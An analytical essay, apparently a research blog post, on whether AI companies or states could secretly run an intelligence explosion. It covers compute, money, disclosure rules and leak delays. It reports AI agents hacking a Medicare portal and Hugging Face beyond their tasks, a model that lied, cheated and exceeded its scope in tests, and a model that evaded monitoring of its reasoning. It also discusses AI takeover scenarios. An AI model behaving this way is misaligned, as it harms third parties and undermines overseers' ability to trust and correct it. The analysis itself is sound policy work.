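In 2025, calebp gave three reasons why AI companies weren't already working in secret. Some founders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, seemed to enjoy building in public. A well-known product attracts job applicants. Investors also care about revenue and user growth, which a company can't show them if its product is secret. Founders can change their minds, and hiring matters less as AI takes over more of the work, so the hardest question is how a secretive company would raise money.

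### Could a company afford it?

calebp wasn't sure what an intelligence explosion would cost. A naive extrapolation from training costs gave a range of $70 million to $2 trillion, and the post takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main scenario because that is somewhere in the middle on a logarithmic scale. The exact midpoint on that scale is about $12 billion, so most of the main scenario lies on the expensive side. The two ends of the full range differ by a factor of almost 30,000, which makes this more of a placeholder than an estimate.

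For comparison, calebp looked up some of the largest privately funded projects. The Channel Tunnel cost $21 billion in current money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion. Saudi Aramco's share sale raised $30 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. By those standards, $100 billion would have been a lot to raise for a secret project.

Anthropic could pay that much by the end of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the company's cash position from its filing before going public. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced how much it raised from the public offering and from a private share sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The revenue and spending commitments come from Reuters's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

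| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion |
| Public share sale, November 2026 | $91.6 billion |
| Private share sale, November 2026 | $26.0 billion |
| Annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing | Nearly $900 billion |

The first three rows add up to about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and the company's spending since June. That is two and a half times the top of calebp's main scenario and an eighth of $2 trillion. OpenAI is also large enough to pay for a project in the main scenario's range. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports a source's claim that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

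But Anthropic has already promised much of its money to suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported about $450 billion of mostly non-cancellable cloud agreements that run for seven to ten years. If the whole $900 billion falls due over a similar period, Anthropic owes $90 billion to $130 billion a year. Its cash would cover that for two to three years without any revenue, ignoring salaries and other costs. Those payments would also buy the computers a secret project needs, so Anthropic could afford an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months.

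A longer one would be harder to pay for, because the company would have to keep selling something. The weaker models that calebp suggests selling would be cheaper to run and need less protection. In 2026, however, customers switched quickly when another company had a better model. thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter partly because its models were relatively weak, and expected it to recover after releasing Opus 5.5. The Reuters story cites a survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. A company that kept its best work in-house would have to compete with those as well. It could probably keep its customers if its research was far enough ahead to make even its weaker products the best on the market.

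Investors don't seem to insist on full disclosure. They bought Anthropic's shares two weeks after METR reported on three models that the company hadn't released. thezvi reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. On that reading, investors were knowingly paying for the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

Selling shares to the public forced Anthropic to disclose more. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warns new models could develop so quickly that the company may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic has also said it is considering tighter human oversight of some research decisions. Readers can't tell from these statements whether such rapid development has started. American securities law requires a listed company to publish quarterly accounts and not mislead investors,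 but it doesn't generally require the company to announce each advance in its laboratory. OpenAI has fewer of these duties for now because it has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Kokotajlo's forecast

In an AI Futures Project essay published in April 2025 after about a year in draft, Kokotajlo expected the existence of AGI to be "a closely guarded secret for some months", with only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff knowing what the latest systems could do. He guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected leaders to lengthen that gap once they had AGI, even while they used it to build more powerful systems. The main exception he allowed was if training turned out to need millions of customers.

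Kokotajlo also expected the leaders to tell the White House, whatever their intentions. If they didn't tell the President and an employee then spoke up, he might shut the project down. If he already knew about it and had agreed to help protect it from China, he would see that employee as a traitor. So in Kokotajlo's scenario, part of the home government knows about the project, but Congress and the public don't.

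Kokotajlo has two main objections to this. First, too few people would be checking whether the AI was safe. Perhaps a few dozen would study whether the newest systems were misaligned, meaning that they had goals their developers didn't intend, and an equally small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that this group wrongly believes to be safe. Second, even if the AI is safe, whoever controls it could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for well-meaning people to get control of such an AI first. He now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse their power, for example to avoid a trial over reckless decisions they had made earlier.

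He doesn't want companies to publish their model weights, which would give them to terrorists too. His compromise has several parts:

- Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a company's models passed certain test scores, it would publish the best results of its internal systems.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company.
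- The company would publish its argument for why its systems are safe and let employees criticise it in public.

He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on the safety arguments.

The reader who worried about speeding up domestic competitors, commenting under a copy of the AI Futures Project essay, also thought that publicity would help those competitors raise money. Access to the models would also let them train their own models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. Another reader replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is going on already, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype without credible public evidence. This reader thought the better question was whether a closer race would make American companies spend less on safety, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of involving more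 people. The first reader had some sympathy with this, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending overall at 2% to 20%.

The distillation worry applies to only some of Kokotajlo's proposals. A competitor could train on the answers that 10,000 researchers get from a model, but not on a table of test scores. Publishing scores and dates would give rivals much less help than giving researchers access would, and would still show outsiders how fast the company was progressing. Rivals might use the scores to persuade investors, although the leading companies already had plenty of investors in 2026.

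### What came out in 2026, and how late

Several cases from 2026 have dates that allow a comparison with Kokotajlo's guess.

| What happened | When | When outsiders learned | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests | From April | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Government on 10 September, public in late September | 12 weeks for the government, about 14 for the public | OpenAI, then the prime minister |
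| OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | 3 to 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic finished training the oldest of three internal models that METR studied | July | METR's findings on 5 November | 3 to 4 months | METR, with access from Anthropic |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | After an incident on 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days | OpenAI |
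| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Date not public | 28 September | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them and dates the breach to early on 19 June, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

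OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. OpenAI may therefore have taken as long as 54 days to notice what its own agent had done, and it took another 29 to tell the agency. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, the first delay is more worrying for anyone who hopes to follow an intelligence explosion from outside.

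The news also travelled slowly inside the government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, because it had just promised to report incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve. The public may therefore not hear about an incident when a government does, even if the incident is fairly minor and the government is the victim.

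GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because no outsider had been harmed. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI then confirmed that it had held the model back, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders might eventually have wondered why a model due in October hadn't appeared, but a model that a company built only for its own research would have no launch date to miss.

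OpenAI has also disclosed dangerous abilities that it could have kept secret for longer. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the original Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already warned that this might happen, and it began releasing the model two days after the announcement. This suggests that a planned release encourages disclosure, since customers and governments would want to know what the model can do before it arrives.

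Disclosures tied to a release can leave out internal models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, High means roughly that the model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. The statement would still be true if an internal model had reached that level months earlier.

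The hacking cases in the table probably overstate how quickly news gets out. Hugging Face went public within days because it had noticed an intruder, but faster research has no victims who could report it. All that outsiders knew about Anthropic's three internal models by November came from the company or from people it had let in. METR's findings came out after three to four months, and Anthropic released Mythos to the public four months after first using it internally. Both delays are at the low end of Kokotajlo's guess. A company can also announce results without releasing the model, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model. The table can only include secrets that came out, so the longest delays may be missing.

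### What a self-reported 26% can tell outsiders

Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, which weakens it as evidence. Anthropic decided what counted as a piece of research and how little supervision made a task count as led by AI, and its own models then rated the work. Changing either definition or the way the models rated the work could change the figure even if the research stayed the same.

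Even an accurate share isn't a measure of speed. Suppose AI leads a share s of a fixed list of research tasks and does them k times as fast as people did, while the remaining tasks take as long as before. Then:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

| Share led by AI | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
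| 75% | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20.00 |

At 26%, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast in this model, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. The two numbers measure different things, since METR looked at test scores. But the model also leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead, and the experiments a company would have skipped without cheap AI labour. An outsider who relied on the 26% alone could easily have underestimated the acceleration.

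The table also shows why the timing of the reports matters. A few percentage points barely change the upper limit when the share is low, but between 75% and 95% the limit rises from 4 to 20. Anthropic's share went from 1% to 26% in about half a year. A company that reported twice a year could publish a share that looked manageable and go through the most important part of the change before its next report.

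It is unclear whether a company would want to overstate or understate such a number. Anthropic published the 26% two months before its share sale, when a high figure might have impressed investors, but a company that feared regulation would prefer a low one. The only check available is partial. It gives some evidence against exaggeration, because both of Anthropic's own estimates of its acceleration were lower than METR's. However, it concerned a different measure, and METR could make it only because Anthropic agreed.

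OpenAI measures its progress differently. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company said in September it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, so outsiders can't use them to tell which company is further along.

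OpenAI does have a definition that refers to speed. Under the 2025 version of its rules, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by making a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. That is close to a definition of an intelligence explosion, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has met it. And because the speedup must last several months, much of a short explosion could be over before anyone had to declare it.

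The company's test scores may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so both the company and its inspectors could misjudge how it behaves outside tests.

### What companies have to disclose

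The rules and pledges below would reveal some facts about a secret project, but none clearly requires a company to say how much its research has sped up.

| Rule or pledge | What it covers | Who gets the information | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powerful general-purpose models, their risks and serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
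| California, SB 53 | Safety plans, risks from internal use and critical incidents | The public for plans, a state office for the rest | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety plans and critical incidents | The public for plans, a state office for incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Includes protection for staff who raise safety concerns | Depends on what staff report | 1 January 2027 |
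| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Mostly people the company chooses | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever access the company agrees to | The evaluators, then the public in part | OpenAI's agreements signed 16 November 2026, voluntary |

The EU's law has the lowest threshold for computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Grok 4's training took about fifty times as much. Developers of such models must also assess the risks and report serious incidents. But these duties mainly concern models placed on the European market. Most of them probably wouldn't apply to a model that was kept inside the company and not used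 in its products. The Act also exempts AI for purely military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't expose a government project.

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering internal deployment. It applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A researcher who expected an intelligence explosion to be dangerous might well mention it in such an assessment. The office would then know about it, but the summaries are confidential.

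California's threshold could also miss important models. GPT-5 falls below the threshold if the estimate of 6×10²⁵ operations is right, although the older GPT-4.5 was well above it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Medicare breach caused no injuries or large losses, so the law probably wouldn't have required a report even if the agent had broken into a Californian agency.

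New York will give developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Its law otherwise largely follows California's, so the authorities should learn of incidents sooner but learn little more about the pace of research. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's applied to anything that happened in 2026.

The White House accord covers more of the leading American companies than any single pledge before it, but the companies can break it without legal consequences. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump described it as a way for them to "self-police". An outside auditor could in principle notice that AI had taken over most of the research, but the companies haven't promised that the public would hear about it.

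OpenAI presented its first embedded evaluators as a way of honouring the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI gives each group only what it needs for its assessment, which can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff.

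Apollo's terms show how much of this could reach the public. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

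These conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to bury a bad result completely. But Apollo's team is there to find out whether models have secretly worked against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and none of its four questions is about how fast OpenAI's research is going. The data OpenAI later released on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time may be more useful for that. If OpenAI kept such a series up to date and included its internal models, outsiders would have the dated measurements they need to see an acceleration.

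## How fast could a small hidden project advance?

A project that published nothing and stayed small would avoid most disclosure rules and attract few inspectors. It would also have fewer chips, so it could run fewer AI agents to do research. With 1/200 of the compute for its agents, Anthropic could have run about 150 of them at a time in August 2026 instead of 30,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told a reader of its blog that returns to scale in AI are strong and that winner-take-all dynamics will intensify once an intelligence explosion begins. He thinks small outfits would find it very hard to compete with the giant data centres.

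Slow progress also makes a project harder to hide, because the secret has to last longer. If one person in 200 talks each year, as in the simple model of leaks, a team of 20 has a 90% chance of staying silent for one year but only a 37% chance of staying silent for ten. A team of 200 would run the same risk in a single year. Cutting a project's staff to a tenth therefore doesn't reduce the risk of a leak if the work then takes ten times as long.

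### How much compute could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project tried to quantify this trade-off for Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the authors put the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

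Under the agreement, both countries move their AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. The obvious way to cheat is to keep some chips back. A supplement on covert projects estimates how many, in a passage that a reader quoted under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and American enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the estimate leaves a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. American officials might also have strong suspicions without unambiguous evidence.

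In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same reader said the authors' median was 1.5 million. A member of the team pointed out that this was before accounting for detection. The covert Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world total.

Other descriptions of Plan A give similar shares. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. Alexander wrote some of the text of Plan A, so his figure isn't an independent check.

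Estimates from outside the team are higher. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling on hidden chips comes to about 5% of the world's stock, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone was about 3% of the world's AI compute. For the hidden share to fall below 1.4%, the United States would need to enforce an agreement better than it has enforced its export controls, or the legal stock would have to grow much faster than the hidden stock. The scenario relies partly on that growth. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be only 0.3% of 200 million H100e, but still more than the scenario's covert project has.

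### From less compute to less speed

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. On this estimate, extra compute speeds up progress a lot but less than proportionally, perhaps because ten times as many AI researchers would partly duplicate one another's work.

Applying the same factor again for each further factor of ten gives:

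Slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ r)

Here r is how many times smaller the hidden project's compute is. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e, or 100 million, goes to AI research. The hidden project has 500,000, so r is 200, which is 2.3 factors of ten. Six to the power of 2.3 is about 62, so the hidden explosion would go about 62 times slower. With 3.5 or 8 in place of 6, it would go about 18 or 120 times slower.

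| Hidden compute | Share of world total | Times less than open research | Slowdown, central | Slowdown, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | 500 | 126 | 29 to 274 |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 200 | 62 | 18 to 120 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 67 | 26 | 10 to 44 |
| 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | 36 | 16 | 7 to 25 |

All these figures are extrapolations, because the AI Futures Project's guess covers a single factor of ten, and nobody knows whether the relation holds over a factor of 100 or more. A very small project might be unable to test ideas at the scale where they matter, which would make it even slower than the table suggests. Or it might concentrate on the experiments that need the least compute and lose less speed than expected.

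The comparison is also between the hidden project and all the open research in the world. That makes sense for Plan A, in which developers have to publish their findings, but in an ordinary race the rival is one company. If the leading company had a quarter of the world's research compute, the project with 500,000 H100e would have a fiftieth as much compute as that company and advance about 21 times slower.

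In the scenario, the hidden project moves faster than the formula implies. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in early 2030, when open developers would have been about a year away, so the reader asked why one year of work should take the hidden project more than ten. A member of the team answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. But at 1/62 of the speed, one year of work would take 62 years, not 14. The hidden project is most likely faster than that because it can read what the open projects publish, so it doesn't have to discover everything itself.

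Alexander says a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" for an intelligence explosion. The formula gives about a 15-fold slowdown for that share, which would turn one year into about 15. The two estimates agree, but the agreement depends on the project's share of compute and on how close the world was to superintelligence when the pause began.

We can apply the same relation to a smaller gap without extrapolating. Suppose that in 2026 a hidden project had 100,000 H100e and Anthropic had about 790,000 for everything except serving customers, a rough estimate based on its accounts. With eight times less compute, the hidden project would progress about five times slower, with a range of three to six and a half. An intelligence explosion that took Anthropic six months would take the hidden project two and a half years, so Anthropic would finish two years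 earlier.

### The authors' own doubts

The AI Futures Project is still substantially uncertain about these figures, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario. They think further work could improve the analysis a good deal and might also reveal new ways to deter or detect such projects.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimated factor of six comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. It is also unclear how much progress would slow if developers could no longer run large experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers the related possibility that developers need fast-growing compute to find better algorithms at all. If they do, a project with a fixed stock of hidden chips could stall long before it reached superintelligence.

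A hidden project's chips would also wear out. One reader of the scenario believed that most AI chips last about five years, and couldn't remember the scenario addressing this. If that is right, a 14-year project would have to replace all its chips at least twice while inspectors were tracking new ones from the factory. The five-year figure is only an impression, but some wear is certain, and it would hurt slow projects most.

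### Catching up with other people's work

A hidden project could make up for its lack of compute by stealing what larger projects have already produced. Model weights are the most complete product it could steal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists the theft of weights from data centres among the main kinds of attack and notes that frontier weights result from investments of hundreds of millions of dollars.

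Plan A depends on preventing such theft. In the scenario, developers soon become confident that nobody can steal their weights, and they resume building larger models in January 2030. Plan A says the date isn't crucial, because the developers could stay paused for longer if they weren't confident. But the plan does need everyone to agree, at some point, on whether theft is still possible. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades.

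Stealing a frontier model's weights would give the hidden project a better starting point but no more chips. It could run the model, but in far fewer copies than the owner could, and its further research would still go at the slow pace in the table. The theft would be most valuable if the agreement had stopped everyone else at that model's level, since any further progress would put the thief ahead.

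Algorithms are easier to copy than weights, because a researcher can explain one in a paper. Plan A would make copying easier still by requiring developers to publish their research, and it accepts that a covert project would read it. One author wrote in reply to a reader, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." Plan A would therefore have open projects improve mainly by adding chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms. It also aims to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, since a small hidden project couldn't benefit from them.

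Another reader doubted that regulators could hold algorithms back by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI subtly smarter. By the time American officials understood the method, European and American companies would already have copied it. He had more confidence that governments could control chips and factories, because they are physical objects. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the three feedback loops, worries that Plan A would pile up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly turn all the extra chips to the research it had prevented.

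The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban research into better algorithms for frontier AI. A hidden project would then have much less outside research to copy. But outsiders would find it harder to check compliance, since a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre.

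Distillation requires neither theft nor a published paper. Amuse on X's *China's Two-Front War on American AI*, a hostile commentary, reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million interactions. This is an accusation, and it doesn't include a measure of how much the companies' models improved. The AI Futures Project lists the same gap in its own work and wants better ways to bound how much a covert project could gain from distillation. A hidden project can only distil models that someone lets it use, so the method works best for following the frontier at some distance.

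### A new method that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks a small group could develop superintelligence from a new learning method, closer to the brain's, with few resources and essentially no warning. He rejects the assumption behind all of these calculations, that superintelligence will come from larger versions of today's language models. He calls his scenario a "brain in a box in a basement" and estimates that the final stage of development would take zero to two years.

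The brain is the strongest evidence for this view. The reader who quoted the covert project supplement put the brain's computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, though estimates vary widely. At that rate, a brain performs about 8×10²³ operations in 25 years, less than 1/600 of what Grok 4's training used. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100 equivalents could perform that many in less than 12 days. A cluster of that size draws about 1.4 MW and would not stand out from the air.

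The same reader used this to argue that 1.5 million H100e would be far too much to leave hidden. The project could run a simulated brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months, and then train ten thousand copies of it in different directions. Ten thousand copies at that speed need 10²¹ operations a second, and 1.5 million H100e can supply about 1.2×10²¹ at 40% utilisation. But the project would first need a learning method as good as the brain's, and no one has published one.

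A critic of Byrnes doubted that a good method would be enough. People learn from libraries, schools and companies that took generations to build, so a single brain's computing leaves out much of what makes a person capable. An AI could read the libraries, but the critic's other objection is harder to answer. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess by playing against itself, and it could determine who had won from the rules, but in most fields an AI would have to test its ideas on the outside world and wait for the results. The critic suspected that this testing takes a lot of resources from the beginning, perhaps too many for a covert project.

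Byrnes agrees that an AI couldn't know things it had no way of finding out. He uses "superintelligence" to mean the ability to work things out. One of his examples is an AI that starts with no knowledge of cryptocurrency and, after 24 hours of reading and experimenting with code, understands it better than the world's experts. This could happen in a basement, but his other example, an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of experiments at once, would need laboratories. Outsiders would notice such an AI when it began using the laboratories, but by then the development they had hoped to detect would be over.

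If Byrnes is right, the share of the world's chips that a state can hide hardly matters, since even 0.1% would be more than enough. Who found the algorithm and whether they published it would matter much more. One reader of Plan A, who cited Byrnes, thought the research community would probably discover such an algorithm and publish it. Everyone could then use it, and the owners of the largest clusters could run the most copies. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had it, each could run many superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge. A small project would lead only if it found the algorithm first and kept it secret.

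It is hard to estimate how likely a small hidden project is to discover a way of learning as good as the brain's. The brain proves that such learning is possible with little computing power, but that gives little indication of how long people will take to find out how it works. In the meantime, the leading companies can try far more ideas than a small project can, and their AI systems increasingly do research themselves.

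### Last year's frontier on fewer chips

Even without a breakthrough, better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A run of 5×10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's, would take 73 days on 100,000 H100e. The table shows the compute needed to reach the same capability in later years if algorithms became three or six times more efficient each year. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the pace of improvement matters.

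| Years later | Operations at 3x a year | Chips for a 73-day run | Operations at 6x a year | Chips for a 73-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ | 100,000 H100e | 5×10²⁶ | 100,000 H100e |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁶ | 33,000 H100e | 8.3×10²⁵ | 17,000 H100e |
| 2 | 5.6×10²⁵ | 11,000 H100e | 1.4×10²⁵ | 2,800 H100e |
| 3 | 1.9×10²⁵ | 3,700 H100e | 2.3×10²⁴ | 460 H100e |

The power a project needs would fall from 139 MW at the start to about 5 MW after three years at the slower rate, or 0.6 MW at the faster one. Chips also improve, and at the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, work per watt would grow about fourfold in three years, reducing the power to about 1.3 MW or 0.16 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a search could find undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100e. A project training a model at the original frontier level would drop below that size in a little over two years at the slower rate and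 in about 16 months at the faster one.

Algorithmic progress would also weaken legal limits on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside monitored sites. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained within the upper limit in less than six years. If it fell sixfold a year, that would take three and a half. Sixteen H100e would still need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit on chips would remain effective for longer than the limit on operations. This problem is one reason the institute also wants to restrict research on algorithms.

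Alexander expects this to eventually end agreements like Plan A's. If academic hardware becomes enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers, and neither government could be sure the other was keeping the agreement. So he wants them to finish what they need to do within a few decades.

A small project might gain less from new algorithms than the table shows. One reader of Plan A claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, though he gave no source. If he meant that 90% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, appears only in large training runs, the 27-fold saving after three years at the slower rate would shrink to about 1.4-fold for a small project. The project would then need about 72,000 H100e instead of 3,700.

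Falling compute requirements don't give a small project the lead, because large projects can use the same algorithms. After three years, a developer that still has 100,000 H100e can train with 27 times as much effective compute, while the small project has only just matched the developer's old model. A project with 1/200 of a frontier developer's compute would need about five years to repeat one of today's frontier training runs if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or about three years if it improved sixfold. The small project would also have too few chips to run many copies of its model, so it would get less research done even if the model were as good a researcher as a frontier developer's.

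A hidden project has a better chance of catching up if the frontier stops advancing. The draft treaty paper offers a guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused on its own. A hidden project with far fewer chips would take longer, but could have enough time under an agreement that lasts for decades. A member of the AI Futures Project raised this possibility while discussing a complete halt in which governments also dismantle the chip industry. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has powerful AI. In a world that had given up powerful AI, the same project might make 10- to 100-fold algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040 and be a few years away from fully automating AI research.

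The reader who proposed the halt was less worried. He put the chance that espionage would expose such a project above 70%, and expected bombing to follow. He also thought a hidden superintelligence would usually need to build robots and factories before it could defeat a major power, and that these would be easy to notice in a world without advanced computing. Plan A's world might be more vulnerable in this respect, because a hidden AI smarter than the legal ones could try to take over existing data centres and robots.
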